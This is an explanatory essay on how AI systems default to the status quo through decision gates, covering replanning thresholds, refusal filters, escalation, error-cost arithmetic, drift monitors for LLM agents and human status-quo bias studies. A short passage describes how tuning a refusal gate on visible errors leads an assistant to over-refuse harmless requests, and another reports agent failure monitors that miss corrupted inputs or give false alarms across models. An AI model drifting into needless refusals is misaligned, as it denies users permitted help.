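# Status-quo defaults in AI decisions and the biases they hide

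## What does it mean for an AI decision to default to the status quo?

Many AI systems continue what they are doing, such as following a travel plan, holding a conversation or monitoring a video feed, unless they decide to change course. They make that decision only from time to time. Engineers have good reasons to build systems this way. For example, working out a whole new plan every few seconds is slow and expensive. But this design gives the current course an advantage, because the system can stay on it without ever having compared it to the alternatives.

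Suppose an AI agent books a client on flight A, which leaves in the morning. The airline later moves the departure to the afternoon, so the client will land just before a dinner they wanted to reach with time to spare. Flight A is still running, but it is now a poor choice. Seats are also available on flight B, which leaves in the morning and costs a little more, and flight C, which is cheap but has a long layover.

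The agent could score all three flights for price, timing and comfort, and choose the highest. Suppose the scores, after subtracting the switching fee from B and C, are 60 for A, 68 for B and 45 for C. The client then switches to B. In a one-stage choice like this, the agent compares the current option and its alternatives together and favors none of them, so Monday's purchase affects the result only through the fee.

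Or the agent could first decide whether to change the booking at all, and look for a replacement only if the answer is yes. That first decision is a gate. The status quo is whatever the system is already doing, or will do unless the gate opens, which here means keeping flight A. The threshold is how strong the case for change must be to open the gate. If the agent is instructed to rebook only for a gain of ten points, B's lead of eight is too small and the client flies on A.

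Thresholds are rarely that visible. "Change the booking only if necessary" also sets a threshold, but doesn't specify how high it is. The agent may also answer the question without having looked up B, in which case it is comparing A with a vague idea of the alternatives. On the other hand, a gate that compared A with the best alternative and opened for any gain would also put the client on B, so how much inertia a gate adds depends on what it compares and how large a gain it requires.

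A gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is staying when changing would have been better, such as staying on flight A when B was the better flight. A false alarm is changing, refusing or alerting when staying would have been better. Switching to B would be a false alarm if its score came from an old timetable and it actually lands at midnight. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

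An alternative is better than the current plan only if it is still better after counting the downsides of switching. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives a model in which even a perfectly managed agent sometimes keeps executing a plan it would never pick if it were starting fresh, because each revision has downsides, including for people who have arranged their own affairs around the plan. So keeping flight A is not necessarily a mistake just because nobody would book it today.

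Travel agents already differ in how much weight they give to the existing plan. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three designs for revising an itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. The first solves the updated request from scratch, without using the old itinerary. The second rebuilds the old plan as a tree of tasks, replaces the branch that failed, and widens the repair only if the small fix doesn't work. The third has a language model add, replace or delete items and keep everything else unchanged. In all of these cases something in the plan is no longer available, so if the trip can still be saved, the agent must change something, and the only question is how much of the rest to keep. An agent whose flight has only got worse also has the easier option of doing nothing.

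### Where the gate sits

The simplest gates are written in program code. The booking agent might run a script that reads the airline's status feed and starts a new search only if the feed shows "cancelled". Flight A's new departure time would not start a search. The baseline agent in *Ego2World* (2026), a test environment built from cooking videos, uses similar triggers. It replans when an action fails or when it has not observed an object it needs for more than a set number of steps, but not when a better plan becomes available.

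Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a more general version for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A hook is a check that users attach to a fixed point in the agent's work, such as just before it runs a command. In the guide's example, a script scans each file-removal command for the form that wipes whole directories. If the script finds that form, it returns "deny". Otherwise, it exits with no output, which counts as no decision rather than approval, and the command moves on to the normal permission checks.

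A gate can also be a yes/no question in a prompt, with code that acts on the answer. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* guide gives a sample prompt that lists forbidden kinds of content, inserts the user's message and ends with "Should the above user input be blocked?" The system sends a stock refusal if the answer is "yes" and lets the message through if it is "no". For agents, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends calling a language model after every step of a plan. The model receives the goal and the original plan, then decides whether to continue, write a new plan or declare the task complete.

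The question can also be worded so that "yes" favours the status quo. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) contains a prompt for a web agent whose first plan has failed, which includes the question "Is the original plan salvageable?" Here, "yes" favours keeping what worked rather than starting over.

The hardest gates to see are trained habits, where a model that produces nothing special thereby continues. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, train a language model to play a survival game through text. At each step the model either opens its output with a marker and a new plan, or writes only its next action, and then the previous plan stands. Their notation makes the default explicit. With a decision d that is 1 for "plan" and 0 for "don't", the plan p at step t is

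p(t) = d(t) × new plan + (1 − d(t)) × p(t−1)

No separate component decides when to make a new plan. The model should do so only when the expected gain in future reward over keeping the old plan outweighs the drawbacks of planning, which include the extra text, the delay, and the dithering caused by too many revisions. The model never calculates this comparison. Training rewards it for progress in the game, with a penalty for the length of its plans, and the resulting threshold is stored in its weights.

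Lu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, train a similar habit into an assistant that watches live video. For each one-second chunk, the model produces either a reply or a special token that stands for silence. Silence is right at most moments, so the training data contain far more silence than speech. The researchers warn that ordinary training could therefore leave the model "overly biased toward predicting silence". To prevent this, they divide the weight of each silent message by the number of silent messages in the training sample, so that all the silence together counts for about as much as the one reply.

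*Proact-VL* (2026), another video companion, avoids a silence token. The model computes a score, speaks if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise emits a fixed placeholder. It uses this design partly because the probability of a silence token shifts with the settings used to sample text, which makes a threshold on it unreliable. Anyone with access can read a threshold in the code or reword a prompt, but to find out how high a trained gate is set, somebody has to watch how the model behaves over many cases.

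### Action, inaction and who decides which

Gates of this sort matter most in a few settings.

Replanning means replacing an agent's current plan with a new one during a task. The status quo is an action, because the agent carries on with the next step of the plan it already has.

Refusal means declining a request, and over-refusal means declining one that the assistant should have answered. For most assistants, the status quo is to answer, which is again an action.

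Escalation means passing a case to a person or a higher authority instead of handling it as routine. The status quo is not to escalate, which to an observer can look the same as not having noticed a problem.

A single AI agent can have several defaults. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, includes an airline policy with three such rules. Before the agent changes anything in the booking database, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. It must deny requests that break the rules, such as moving a basic economy ticket to another flight. It must transfer the customer to a human if, and only if, the request is outside what it can do. The agent's defaults are therefore to leave the booking unchanged until the customer confirms, to help unless a rule forbids it, and to handle the request without a human if it can.

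Selling flights doesn't require these defaults. An airline could have its agent rebook customers automatically after a schedule change and give them an hour to object, so a customer who did nothing would end up on a different flight. Designers can also set a separate default for breakdowns. Anthropic's hooks let the user choose whether to "continue" or "block" when the check itself fails. NVIDIA's input check lets a message through if the model answers "no", but if the model uses up its token allowance before producing a visible answer, the standard software treats the empty output as unsafe and blocks the message. It is therefore worth checking both what a gate does after a "no" and what it does when it gets no answer.

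### Four ways to arrive at "no change"

In the example of the client and flight A, the agent considers "Should I change the booking?" and answers "no". That may be correct if the fee for B is high enough. But at least four different biases would produce the same answer regardless of which flight is better, and people easily confuse them.

An AI agent may show status quo bias, which means choosing an option more often because it is the current one. For example, it might rate a flight more highly just because the client is already booked on it.

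The agent may favour inaction. If it rebooks the client and flight B strands them, the agent will have caused the harm, whereas if the evening goes badly on flight A, the airline will seem responsible. Omission bias is the preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, lists omission bias and status quo bias under one heading but defines them separately. In everyday cases, both favour the same choice.

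A model that seems to default to the status quo may instead favour the word "no". This would be a yes-no bias, a pull towards one answer to a yes/no question that persists when the question is reversed. A model with this bias towards "no" would give that answer to many questions, whatever their subject.

Or the agent may favour its own earlier choice. It can see in the conversation log that it picked A on Monday and gave its reasons. An agent with choice-supportive bias is more confident in an answer because it can see that it gave that answer, so it would defend A more firmly than if a stranger had booked the seat.

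Small changes to the situation pull these apart. The table leaves out flight C and shows which flight each leaning favours.

| Situation and question | Current option | Inaction | The word "no" | Own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent booked A. "Should I change the booking?" | A | A | A | A |
| The agent booked A. "Should I keep the booking?" | A | A | B | A |
| The agent booked A, and the airline will move the client to B at six o'clock unless the agent objects. "Should I let the move go ahead?" | A | B | A | A |
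| The agent booked B, and the client then switched to A. "Should I change the booking?" | A | A | A | B |

The second row changes only the verb. "No" now means giving up flight A, so a model that leans towards the word "no" answers differently from one that leans towards the current flight. The wordings in real systems differ in the same way. A bias towards "no" would make NVIDIA's filter let more messages through, and would make the web agent with the "salvageable" question discard more of its old plans.

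In the third row, the agent has to act to keep things as they are. The client still holds A, but B is what happens if the agent does nothing. Usually, doing nothing preserves the current state. The psychologists Ritov and Baron separated people's preference for the current state from their preference for inaction in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), using scenarios like this one, where change happens unless somebody acts.

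An agent that sticks with A in all four rows may favour the current option, or it may be right that A is the better flight. Repeating the questions with B as the client's current flight would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that really prefers A would then choose to switch.

A one-stage choice removes most of the ways an agent can default to the status quo. If the agent has to name a flight from a plain list of A, B and C, with no mark on the one the client holds and no log of Monday's purchase, it can't lean towards "no" or answer by doing nothing. But if flight A is labelled "(current booking)", the pull towards the current option can return even without a yes-or-no gate.

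## How much inertia does the gate create by itself?

A gate doesn't have to add inertia. If it opens exactly when the best alternative's expected value, minus the cost of switching, is higher than flight A's, the client ends up on the same flight as under a one-stage choice.

The exception is a tie, which goes to the current flight because the gate allows a switch only for a gain. Ties are rare when the values are finely graded, but common when an agent rates options from 1 to 5. If two equally good flights each get a random whole number from 1 to 5, they tie a fifth of the time, and the gate keeps the current flight 60% of the time instead of 50%.

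A gate can create much more inertia if it requires an alternative to beat the current option by a margin, considers too few alternatives, or compares today only with yesterday. Simple arithmetic gives the size of these effects, and they can occur even if the model has no bias towards the current option or the word "no".

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Many gates work with a probability instead of a value, such as how likely it is that a plan has failed or that a message is harmful. Let p be the probability that changing is right, B the cost of a miss and C the cost of a false alarm. An agent that stays has an expected cost of p × B. An agent that changes has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Changing is cheaper when

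p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (B = 9, C = 1), the agent should change as soon as the probability passes 10%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it should wait until the probability passes 90%. The threshold is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for programs that sort cases into two classes, and points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be right. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) uses the same formula for a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively, where C is what a healthy patient loses through needless treatment and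 B is what an ill patient gains from it.

A gate can create inertia even when the model answers its question correctly. If the question is "Has the plan failed?", "yes" is the better answer only when failure is more likely than not, a threshold of 50%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the plan has failed, and that continuing a failed plan carries a loss of 9 while replanning a sound one carries a loss of 1. "No" is more likely to be right, but continuing has an expected loss of 2.7, against 0.7 for replanning.

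Both costs are differences between two outcomes. If the client would miss the first course of the dinner on either flight, that loss doesn't belong in B. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different starting points, and recommends measuring them all from the agent's position just before the decision. That position is the status quo, but measuring from it doesn't favour keeping it, because changing the starting point adds the same amount to every outcome and leaves the best decision unchanged.

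### What a margin costs

Some gates allow a change only if the estimated gain reaches a set size, as with the agent that rebooks only for ten points or more. To see the effect of this margin, suppose that the true gain from changing is normally distributed across cases, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing is then right half the time. The agent sees only a signal equal to the true gain plus independent noise with the same standard deviation.

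Since half the variance in the signal is noise, the agent's best estimate of the gain is half the signal. A signal of 1.4 means an estimated gain of 0.7. The estimates are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) uses the same set-up to show how far a rational learner should trust a single observation.

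A neutral gate opens whenever the estimate is above 0, which happens in 50% of cases. A gate that requires an estimated gain of 0.5 opens only when the estimate is about 0.71 standard deviations or more above its mean, which happens in 24% of cases.

In this set-up, the share of all cases that are false alarms is half the square of the share in which the agent changes. That gives 0.5²/2 = 12.5% for the neutral gate and 0.24²/2 = 2.9% for the gate with the margin. Changing was right in 50% of all cases. The gate with the margin changes correctly in 24% − 2.9% = 21.1% of all cases, so it misses a needed change in 28.9%, compared with 12.5% for the neutral gate.

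The last column of the table shows how much of the neutral gate's average gain each gate keeps. No gate can do better than the neutral one with this signal.

| Required estimated gain | Changes | Misses | False alarms | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 28.9% | 2.9% | 78% |
| 1 | 8% | 42.4% | 0.3% | 37% |

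A margin of 0.5 halves the number of changes but loses only 22% of the gain, because it blocks the least valuable changes. Those would have gained 0.24 on average, compared with 0.92 for the changes that still go through. A small margin may therefore be worth having if it spares people a lot of disruption. But the loss grows quickly as the margin increases, and a margin of 1 loses most of the gain.

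The margin also implies that a false alarm is about three times as bad as a miss. When the estimated gain is exactly 0.5, the probability that changing is right is 76%, and the cost rule gives that ratio for a 76% threshold. A designer who thinks that ratio is too high should lower the margin, unless switching itself has a downside that the estimate leaves out.

Setting the threshold too low loses just as much of the gain here as setting it too high. A gate that opens for any estimate above −0.5 makes a change in 76% of cases, swaps the two error rates, and also keeps 78% of the gain.

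How often a system changes is weak evidence of whether its gate is biased. Suppose the agent chose its current option well, so that the true gain from changing averages −1 instead of 0. A neutral gate then opens in 8% of cases, the same as the gate in the last row of the table. The neutral gate is right to open so rarely, while the gate in the table misses nearly two thirds of the available gain.

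### The same margin in medical trials

Medical researchers have long used a gate like this to choose treatments. A trial compares standard care with something new, and doctors keep standard care unless the data reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that the new treatment is no better. By convention, the test allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that assumption, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing an improvement that the researchers consider important. Manski objects that nothing in the theory of testing justifies treating the two errors so differently, and that a test takes no account of how much patients lose from each one.

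*Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (Manski and Tetenov, 2020) quantifies this. It starts with an early trial in China that gave 99 patients with severe COVID-19 a pair of antiviral drugs plus standard care, and gave 100 patients standard care alone. Within 28 days, 19.2% of the first group and 25.0% of the second had died. Chance could easily produce a difference that size in such a small trial, and the trial's researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit.

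Manski and Tetenov then asked what would happen if the true death rates were 20% with a new drug and 25% without it. In trials of this size, doctors who wait for a statistically significant result would adopt the new drug 13.2% of the time. Doctors who pick whichever treatment did better in the trial would adopt the new drug 78.8% of the time.

The simple rule leads doctors to adopt a worse drug more often. If the new drug were worse, with a death rate of 30%, it would pass the significance test in 0.3% of trials and the simple rule in about a fifth. To weigh the two errors together, Manski and Tetenov multiply the chance of each error by the deaths it causes, then find the true death rates at which each rule does worst. In its worst case, the significance test leads to 7.1 more deaths per hundred patients than always using the better treatment, and the simple rule leads to 1.2 more. Doctors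 using the test would need about 4,000 patients in each group to do as well as they would using the simple rule with 100.

Favouring standard care is defensible when it has a good record. But Manski and Tetenov argue that standard care for COVID-19 had no such record in early 2020, because doctors were still improvising.

The comparison also shows that a demand for clear evidence creates the most inertia where evidence is scarce. A small real improvement is enough to pass a significance test in a huge trial, but even a large one may fail in a small trial. Similarly, an AI agent told to change plans only if it is confident will tend to keep its current plan when it has investigated very little, whether or not that plan is good.

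When there are more than two options, the gate can keep the current one even though others are better. Manski and Tetenov work through a trial with 500 patients on standard care and 250 on each of four new treatments. The true death rate is 25% with standard care and 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% with the new treatments. With the usual test for multiple comparisons, doctors choose the best treatment 70.6% of the time. They keep standard care, which is only third best, 25.7% of the time and choose the second-best treatment just 3.8% of the time. If they instead pick the treatment with the best trial results, they choose the best one 93% of the time and keep standard care 0.02% of the time.

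### Alternatives the agent never looks up

In a trial, somebody has at least tested the alternatives, but the booking agent may decide about flight A after glancing at one other flight, or without searching at all.

Suppose there are five flights, A and four others, and nothing about them favours one over another for this client in advance. A neutral chooser who examines all five keeps A 20% of the time. A gate that compares A with one other flight, picked at random, keeps A 50% of the time, even though it requires no margin and compares the two flights correctly. The 30-point difference comes from cases where A beat the flight the agent checked, but one of the other three was better.

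A gate that compares A with k random alternatives keeps A with probability 1/(k + 1), so adding a second alternative flight lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

The loss depends on what the agent does when the gate opens. If the values of the five flights follow the same normal distribution, the best of the five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that checks one alternative, and searches all the flights only if that one beats A, averages 0.86 above the mean, or about 74% of what was attainable. An agent that takes the better of A and that alternative averages only 0.56.

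The right comparison for A is the best flight the agent could find, because that is the one the client would switch to. Without searching, the agent can at best have an accurate impression of a typical flight, which A beats half the time.

Looking at more alternatives isn't always safer, though. If the agent knows A's value exactly but has only noisy scores for the other four, then even when all five flights are equally good, at least one of the four will look better than A 94% of the time. An agent that doesn't allow for the noise will usually switch and gain nothing.

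### Checking again and again

Noise has the same effect when an agent repeats a single check many times. The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* recommends deciding after every step whether to replan, so a fifty-step task would go through about fifty gates.

Suppose each of fifty independent checks has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of getting through all fifty without one is 0.98^50, or about 36%. So there is a 64% chance of at least one needless change, even though each check looks very conservative on its own. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of methods for spotting changes in a stream of data, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe the same risk by the average wait until a false alarm. That wait is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 50 checks.

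Repeated checks also make a gate less likely to keep missing a real problem. If the checks are independent, a cautious gate that misses a real problem 80% of the time will miss it ten times in a row only 11% of the time. Over a long task, a gate that looks heavily biased towards the status quo on any single check can therefore end up allowing changes too often.

To keep the chance of a needless change below 5% over fifty checks, the designer has to cut the chance per check from 2% to about 0.1%. With normally distributed noise, that means raising the threshold from about 2.1 standard deviations to 3.1. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, handles this by setting the threshold for whole runs instead of single steps. The software monitors language-model agents as they work and scores how abnormal each step looks. Dubey takes the highest score from each healthy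 run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, would cross it.

All of this assumes that each check brings fresh evidence. If the agent checks flight A against the same outdated timetable fifty times, it will make the same mistake each time. If a shared error makes the gate miss a problem 80% of the time, the chance of missing it stays at 80% however many checks the agent runs. Repeated checks don't raise the chance of a false alarm either, because an error that didn't cause a needless change at the first check won't cause one at the fiftieth. A language model that rereads its own conversation log before every decision may be closer to this case than to fifty independent checks.

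A second check is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Dubey's tests, a language model acting as a judge caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which somebody had corrupted the information the agent was using. The lightweight statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases, so running both would have helped much more than running the judge twice.

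### Losses too small to notice

Even an accurate gate that runs at every step can miss a large change if the change comes in small pieces. Suppose the airline postpones flight A twenty times, by 12 minutes each time, and the agent looks for a new flight only if a delay is longer than an hour. If the agent compares each departure time with the previous one, it never reacts, and the client leaves four hours late.

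A running total solves this, because it reaches exactly one hour after the fifth postponement and passes the threshold at the sixth. An agent that compared each new time with the client's original booking would also notice at the sixth. An agent misses the loss only if it treats the latest situation as the new baseline.

Real measurements go up and down by chance, and a plain total of every bad reading would eventually pass any threshold. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum test, known as CUSUM. In a simple version, the total W after each new loss x is

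W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + x(t) − k).

The allowance k is the loss treated as normal. When things are fine, most readings are below the allowance, so the total keeps falling back to zero and past noise doesn't build up. When losses stay above the allowance, the total climbs. With an allowance of 6 minutes, each 12-minute postponement adds 6 minutes, and the total passes an hour at the eleventh. Page measured how prone a test was to false alarms by the average time until the first one, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the mathematician Gary Lorden's later work on the problem.

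Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. The shift is too small to see in the data, but a cumulative sum detects it 60 observations later. When they halve the threshold to speed up detection, the same stream sets off a false alarm at the 112th observation. Lorden and others proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, Page's test has essentially the shortest possible delay in the worst case. A test that uses only the latest observation has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, so it suits sudden failures, such as a cancelled flight.

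Adding up evidence also helps detect failures in AI agents. Dubey planted failures in 1,002 runs and compared a monitor that accumulates small surprises with one that judges each step by itself. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the failure, and 40 points higher when the run went on for nine steps or more.

But a cumulative sum needs a stable baseline, and AI systems often don't provide one. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests monitors for agents that predict what their surroundings will do next and treat large prediction errors as a warning. Cumulative sums gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the size of the prediction errors varies on its own. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that in long conversations the decline begins at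 the first turn, which leaves no healthy stretch to use as a baseline. Even in dialogues designed to remove that early decline, a cumulative sum rule developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one and 1 of 18 on the other.

Dubey had the same trouble moving a monitor from one model to another. The monitor gave false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and didn't separate good runs from bad, but it worked well again after it was recalibrated on the new model. So a running total can remove the inertia caused by slow drift, but only if someone has measured normal behavior for that particular system.

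### Misses that nobody records

A designer who suspects that a gate is too strict or too loose will probably look at its past mistakes, but the record is usually lopsided because people rarely see how the option they didn't choose would have turned out. A client who is rebooked onto flight B and lands at midnight will complain about the change, while one who stays on flight A and has a slightly worse trip than necessary never hears about flight B. People do notice disasters on the current course, so the mistakes missing from the record are mainly moderate ones.

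Systems that raise alarms have this problem in a simple form, because a person examines the cases the system escalates and nobody examines the rest. *PinSieve* (2026) describes an AI system that a company uses to sort content by quality. Staff usually label the items it escalates, but they see passed items only through sampled audits, and many never get a label. To estimate the misses, the developers weight each audited item by how unlikely it was to be picked. If they audit one passed item in fifty, each miss they find counts as fifty.

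Without a correction like that, tuning makes the gate stricter and stricter. If the log in the worked example records every false alarm but only one miss in ten, it shows errors in 13.8% of cases with no margin, 5.8% with a margin of 0.5, and 4.5% with a margin of 1. The gate therefore seems to improve each time the designer tightens it, while the true error rate rises from 25% to 31.8% and then to 42.7%.

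Leaving nine in ten misses out of the log has the same effect as dividing B by ten in the cost rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%, but tuning on this log would push it to 91%. If the log contains no misses, the gate that scores best on it is one that never opens.

Computer scientists call this kind of learning "apple tasting", because you find out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the example of a company that reads applications to decide whom to interview. It learns a lot about the people it interviews and little about the others. Similarly, a bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a lender that always acts on its current best guess, and never approves a doubtful loan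 to learn from it, does worse than it could.

One-sided records can also push a gate the other way, depending on which decisions people follow up. Suppose an assistant answers by default and its gate decides whether to refuse. A harmful answer may cause a scandal, but refusing a harmless request leaves little trace unless the user complains. The false alarms are therefore hidden, and tuning the gate on the visible errors lowers its threshold and produces more refusals.

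The same thing can happen inside a system that learns from its own experience. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses an agent design in which a fast component scores possible actions and lets only those above a cutoff go ahead. In the worst case, the component gives a good action a low score and the agent never tries it, so the score is never corrected. Adding randomness to the choice doesn't help if it applies only to actions that have already cleared the cutoff.

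If the agent overrates an alternative, it tries it and discovers the error, but if it underrates one, it stays away and goes on underrating it. Denrell calculates the size of this effect for a learner who tries something twice, then tries it ten more times if the first results were above average but only once more if they were below. Although the learner simply averages all the results, the final average is 0.14 standard deviations too low, and 59% of such learners underestimate the option. Even ideal learners, who allow for how little they have seen, mostly end up too pessimistic, although their errors cancel out on average.

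The current option avoids this problem because the agent keeps using it and learning about it. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) argues that this difference alone can make people and organisations look averse to risk and resistant to change when they have only repeated what worked.

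## What do people do when one option is already in place?

Experimenters can rule out the differences in learning that Denrell and March describe by giving everyone the same facts about every option and changing only which option is in place. People still tend to pick an option more often when it is already in place. The size of this effect varies a lot between decisions, and researchers disagree about its cause. The cause matters for AI because some of the proposed explanations apply only to decision-makers who get tired or feel regret.

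### The inherited portfolio

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, ran the experiments that gave the bias its name. They gave a series of imaginary decisions to 486 students, who answered in class without pay. In one version of a question, the student inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses between four investments. In other versions, the great-uncle leaves a portfolio already mostly invested in one of the four, and the student decides whether to leave it there or move it, with insignificant tax and commission on a move. Each student saw only one version.

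The moderate-risk shares have an expected return of 9%. The high-risk shares have an expected return of 28%, but a 30% chance of losing 40% of their value. Treasury bills return an almost certain 9%, and municipal bonds return 6% tax-free. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each investment.

| Investment | When it was already in place | When nothing was in place | When another investment was in place |
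|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when the student had inherited it. But only 18 to 45 students saw each inherited version, and chance could plausibly explain the gap between the first and last columns for every investment except municipal bonds.

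The stronger evidence is the pattern across six questions, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked with two, three and four options. In 46 of 66 cases, an option was most popular when it was in place, less popular when nothing was, and least popular when something else was. They summarised the results in two equations, where N is the option's share when nothing is in place:

share when it is the current option = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

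share when another option is current = 0.83 × N

One interpretation is that about one person in six keeps whatever option is already in place, while everyone else chooses as if there were no existing option. People may not divide neatly into these two groups, but this interpretation makes two other findings easy to understand.

The bias toward the current option grows with the number of options. If two options are equally popular, putting one in place raises its share from 50% to about 59%. With four equally popular options, the share rises from 25% to about 38%. The equations are the same in both cases, but the current option gains more when there are four because more people would otherwise have chosen something else.

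The other finding is that strong preferences weaken the bias. An option that 90% of people would choose anyway gains less than 2 percentage points from being in place, while one that 10% would choose gains about 15. These figures measure an option's popularity in a group, though, not how strongly any one person prefers it.

### Does the effect replicate?

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) estimated that the original experiments had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. They repeated two of the questions online with 311 people. A year later, they asked 316 other people the same two questions and two more. They used the four-option version of each question, and participants had to identify the current option correctly before they could choose.

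The bias appeared again in three questions, which covered the portfolio, a choice between academic jobs, and a government budget split between car safety and road safety. The portfolio effect was the weakest, and for both kinds of shares the differences could have been due to chance. The budget effect was the strongest. In the first round, for each possible split, the odds that people chose it were at least 2.4 times as high when it was already in place as when another split was.

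The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, showed little or no bias in either round, although the original students had shown a clear one. Xiao and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, but their experiment couldn't separate them. The buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, and knows exactly what they will get. People also tend to know which colours they like. Finally, the dealer proposed the current colour, so the buyer has no earlier choice of their own to defend.

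A professor who changes jobs has to move house and make new friends, even if the question leaves this out. So the bias may be weakest when switching takes no money or effort. In other cases, part of what looks like bias may be people sensibly allowing for difficulties that the experimenters left out.

### Prices, quantities and earlier choices

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also measured the bias as a price. They asked some students to imagine running a firm in an old office building and to say how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, better-located one. Other students started in the newer building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. In both cases, the new landlord would pay the moving expenses. The first group valued the difference between the buildings at about 10% of the newer building's rent, and the second at about 22%. Both groups favored the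 building they started in, just as the booking agent favors the current flight when it switches only for a gain of ten points.

When people choose a quantity, they move away from the existing amount but are still influenced by it. Students playing a water commissioner divided scarce water between a town and its farmers after learning how much the previous commissioner had given the town. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous amount was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Tripling the previous amount therefore raised the average by less than a third.

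In another task, students created the status quo themselves. They chose a fleet of leased aircraft for a regional airline for one year, then received a new economic forecast and chose again for a second year, with no charge for changing the fleet. In the version with the clearest effect, 87% chose a large fleet when the first forecast was good, but only 66% did when a good forecast followed a bad one. Two of the four versions found no significant effect, and in one of those the differences were in the opposite direction from what status-quo bias predicts. These experiments therefore give weaker evidence that people stick to their own earlier choices than that they stick to options somebody else put in place.

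### Health plans and pensions

Real decisions have higher stakes, but they also make it harder to tell bias from good sense. In 1980, 62% of the Harvard University employees in a health plan had Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a traditional insurance plan. Other plans then became more popular, mostly among new staff. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees of the same age who had joined a plan at different times. Among those aged 52 to 61, 25% of new enrollees chose Blue Cross, while 50% of those who had enrolled before 1980 still had it. For those aged 21 to 31, the figures were 6% and 27%.

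In most years, fewer than 4% of members changed plan. About ten times as many would have had to switch for the older members' choices to resemble the new members'. The exception was the year Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan, when 466 members, about 5% of everyone enrolled, moved to it from the standard one.

That exception may point to bias, because people moved easily to something familiar. It can also be explained without bias, since the cheaper plan let members keep their choice of doctor, while joining a rival plan could mean leaving a doctor they had seen for years. New employees had less to lose by joining a rival plan.

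Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at a retirement scheme for university teachers, who could change how they divided new contributions between bonds and shares once a year at no charge. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, and only a third thought their original division had been an informed choice. Yet long-standing members divided their money much as new members did, so the lack of changes isn't good evidence of bias. We also can't tell from these records whether people who kept their division would have been happier if they had changed it. The economist Steven Levitt later studied whether people are happier after a change by having them toss a coin over decisions they were struggling with.

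### Losses, inaction or regret

Some reasons for staying are sensible. Switching can take time or money, and so can finding and analysing alternatives. A person who has forgotten why they chose something may also reasonably assume that they had a good reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that this could explain some of the answers to the safety-budget question, which gives almost no information about which split is better. Xiao and colleagues found the strongest effect on this same question.

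A popular psychological explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias*, describe an economist who bought wine at $10 a bottle and saw its price rise to $200. He would neither sell at that price nor buy another bottle. On their account, people treat what they have as the starting point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

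Suppose that moving from flight A to flight B gains a client 30 points for timing and loses 20 for price. A client who weighs gains and losses equally would switch. If losses count double, the move is worth 30 − 40 = −10, and the client stays on A. A client who starts on B would also stay, because moving to A gains 20 points and loses 30, which counts as 60.

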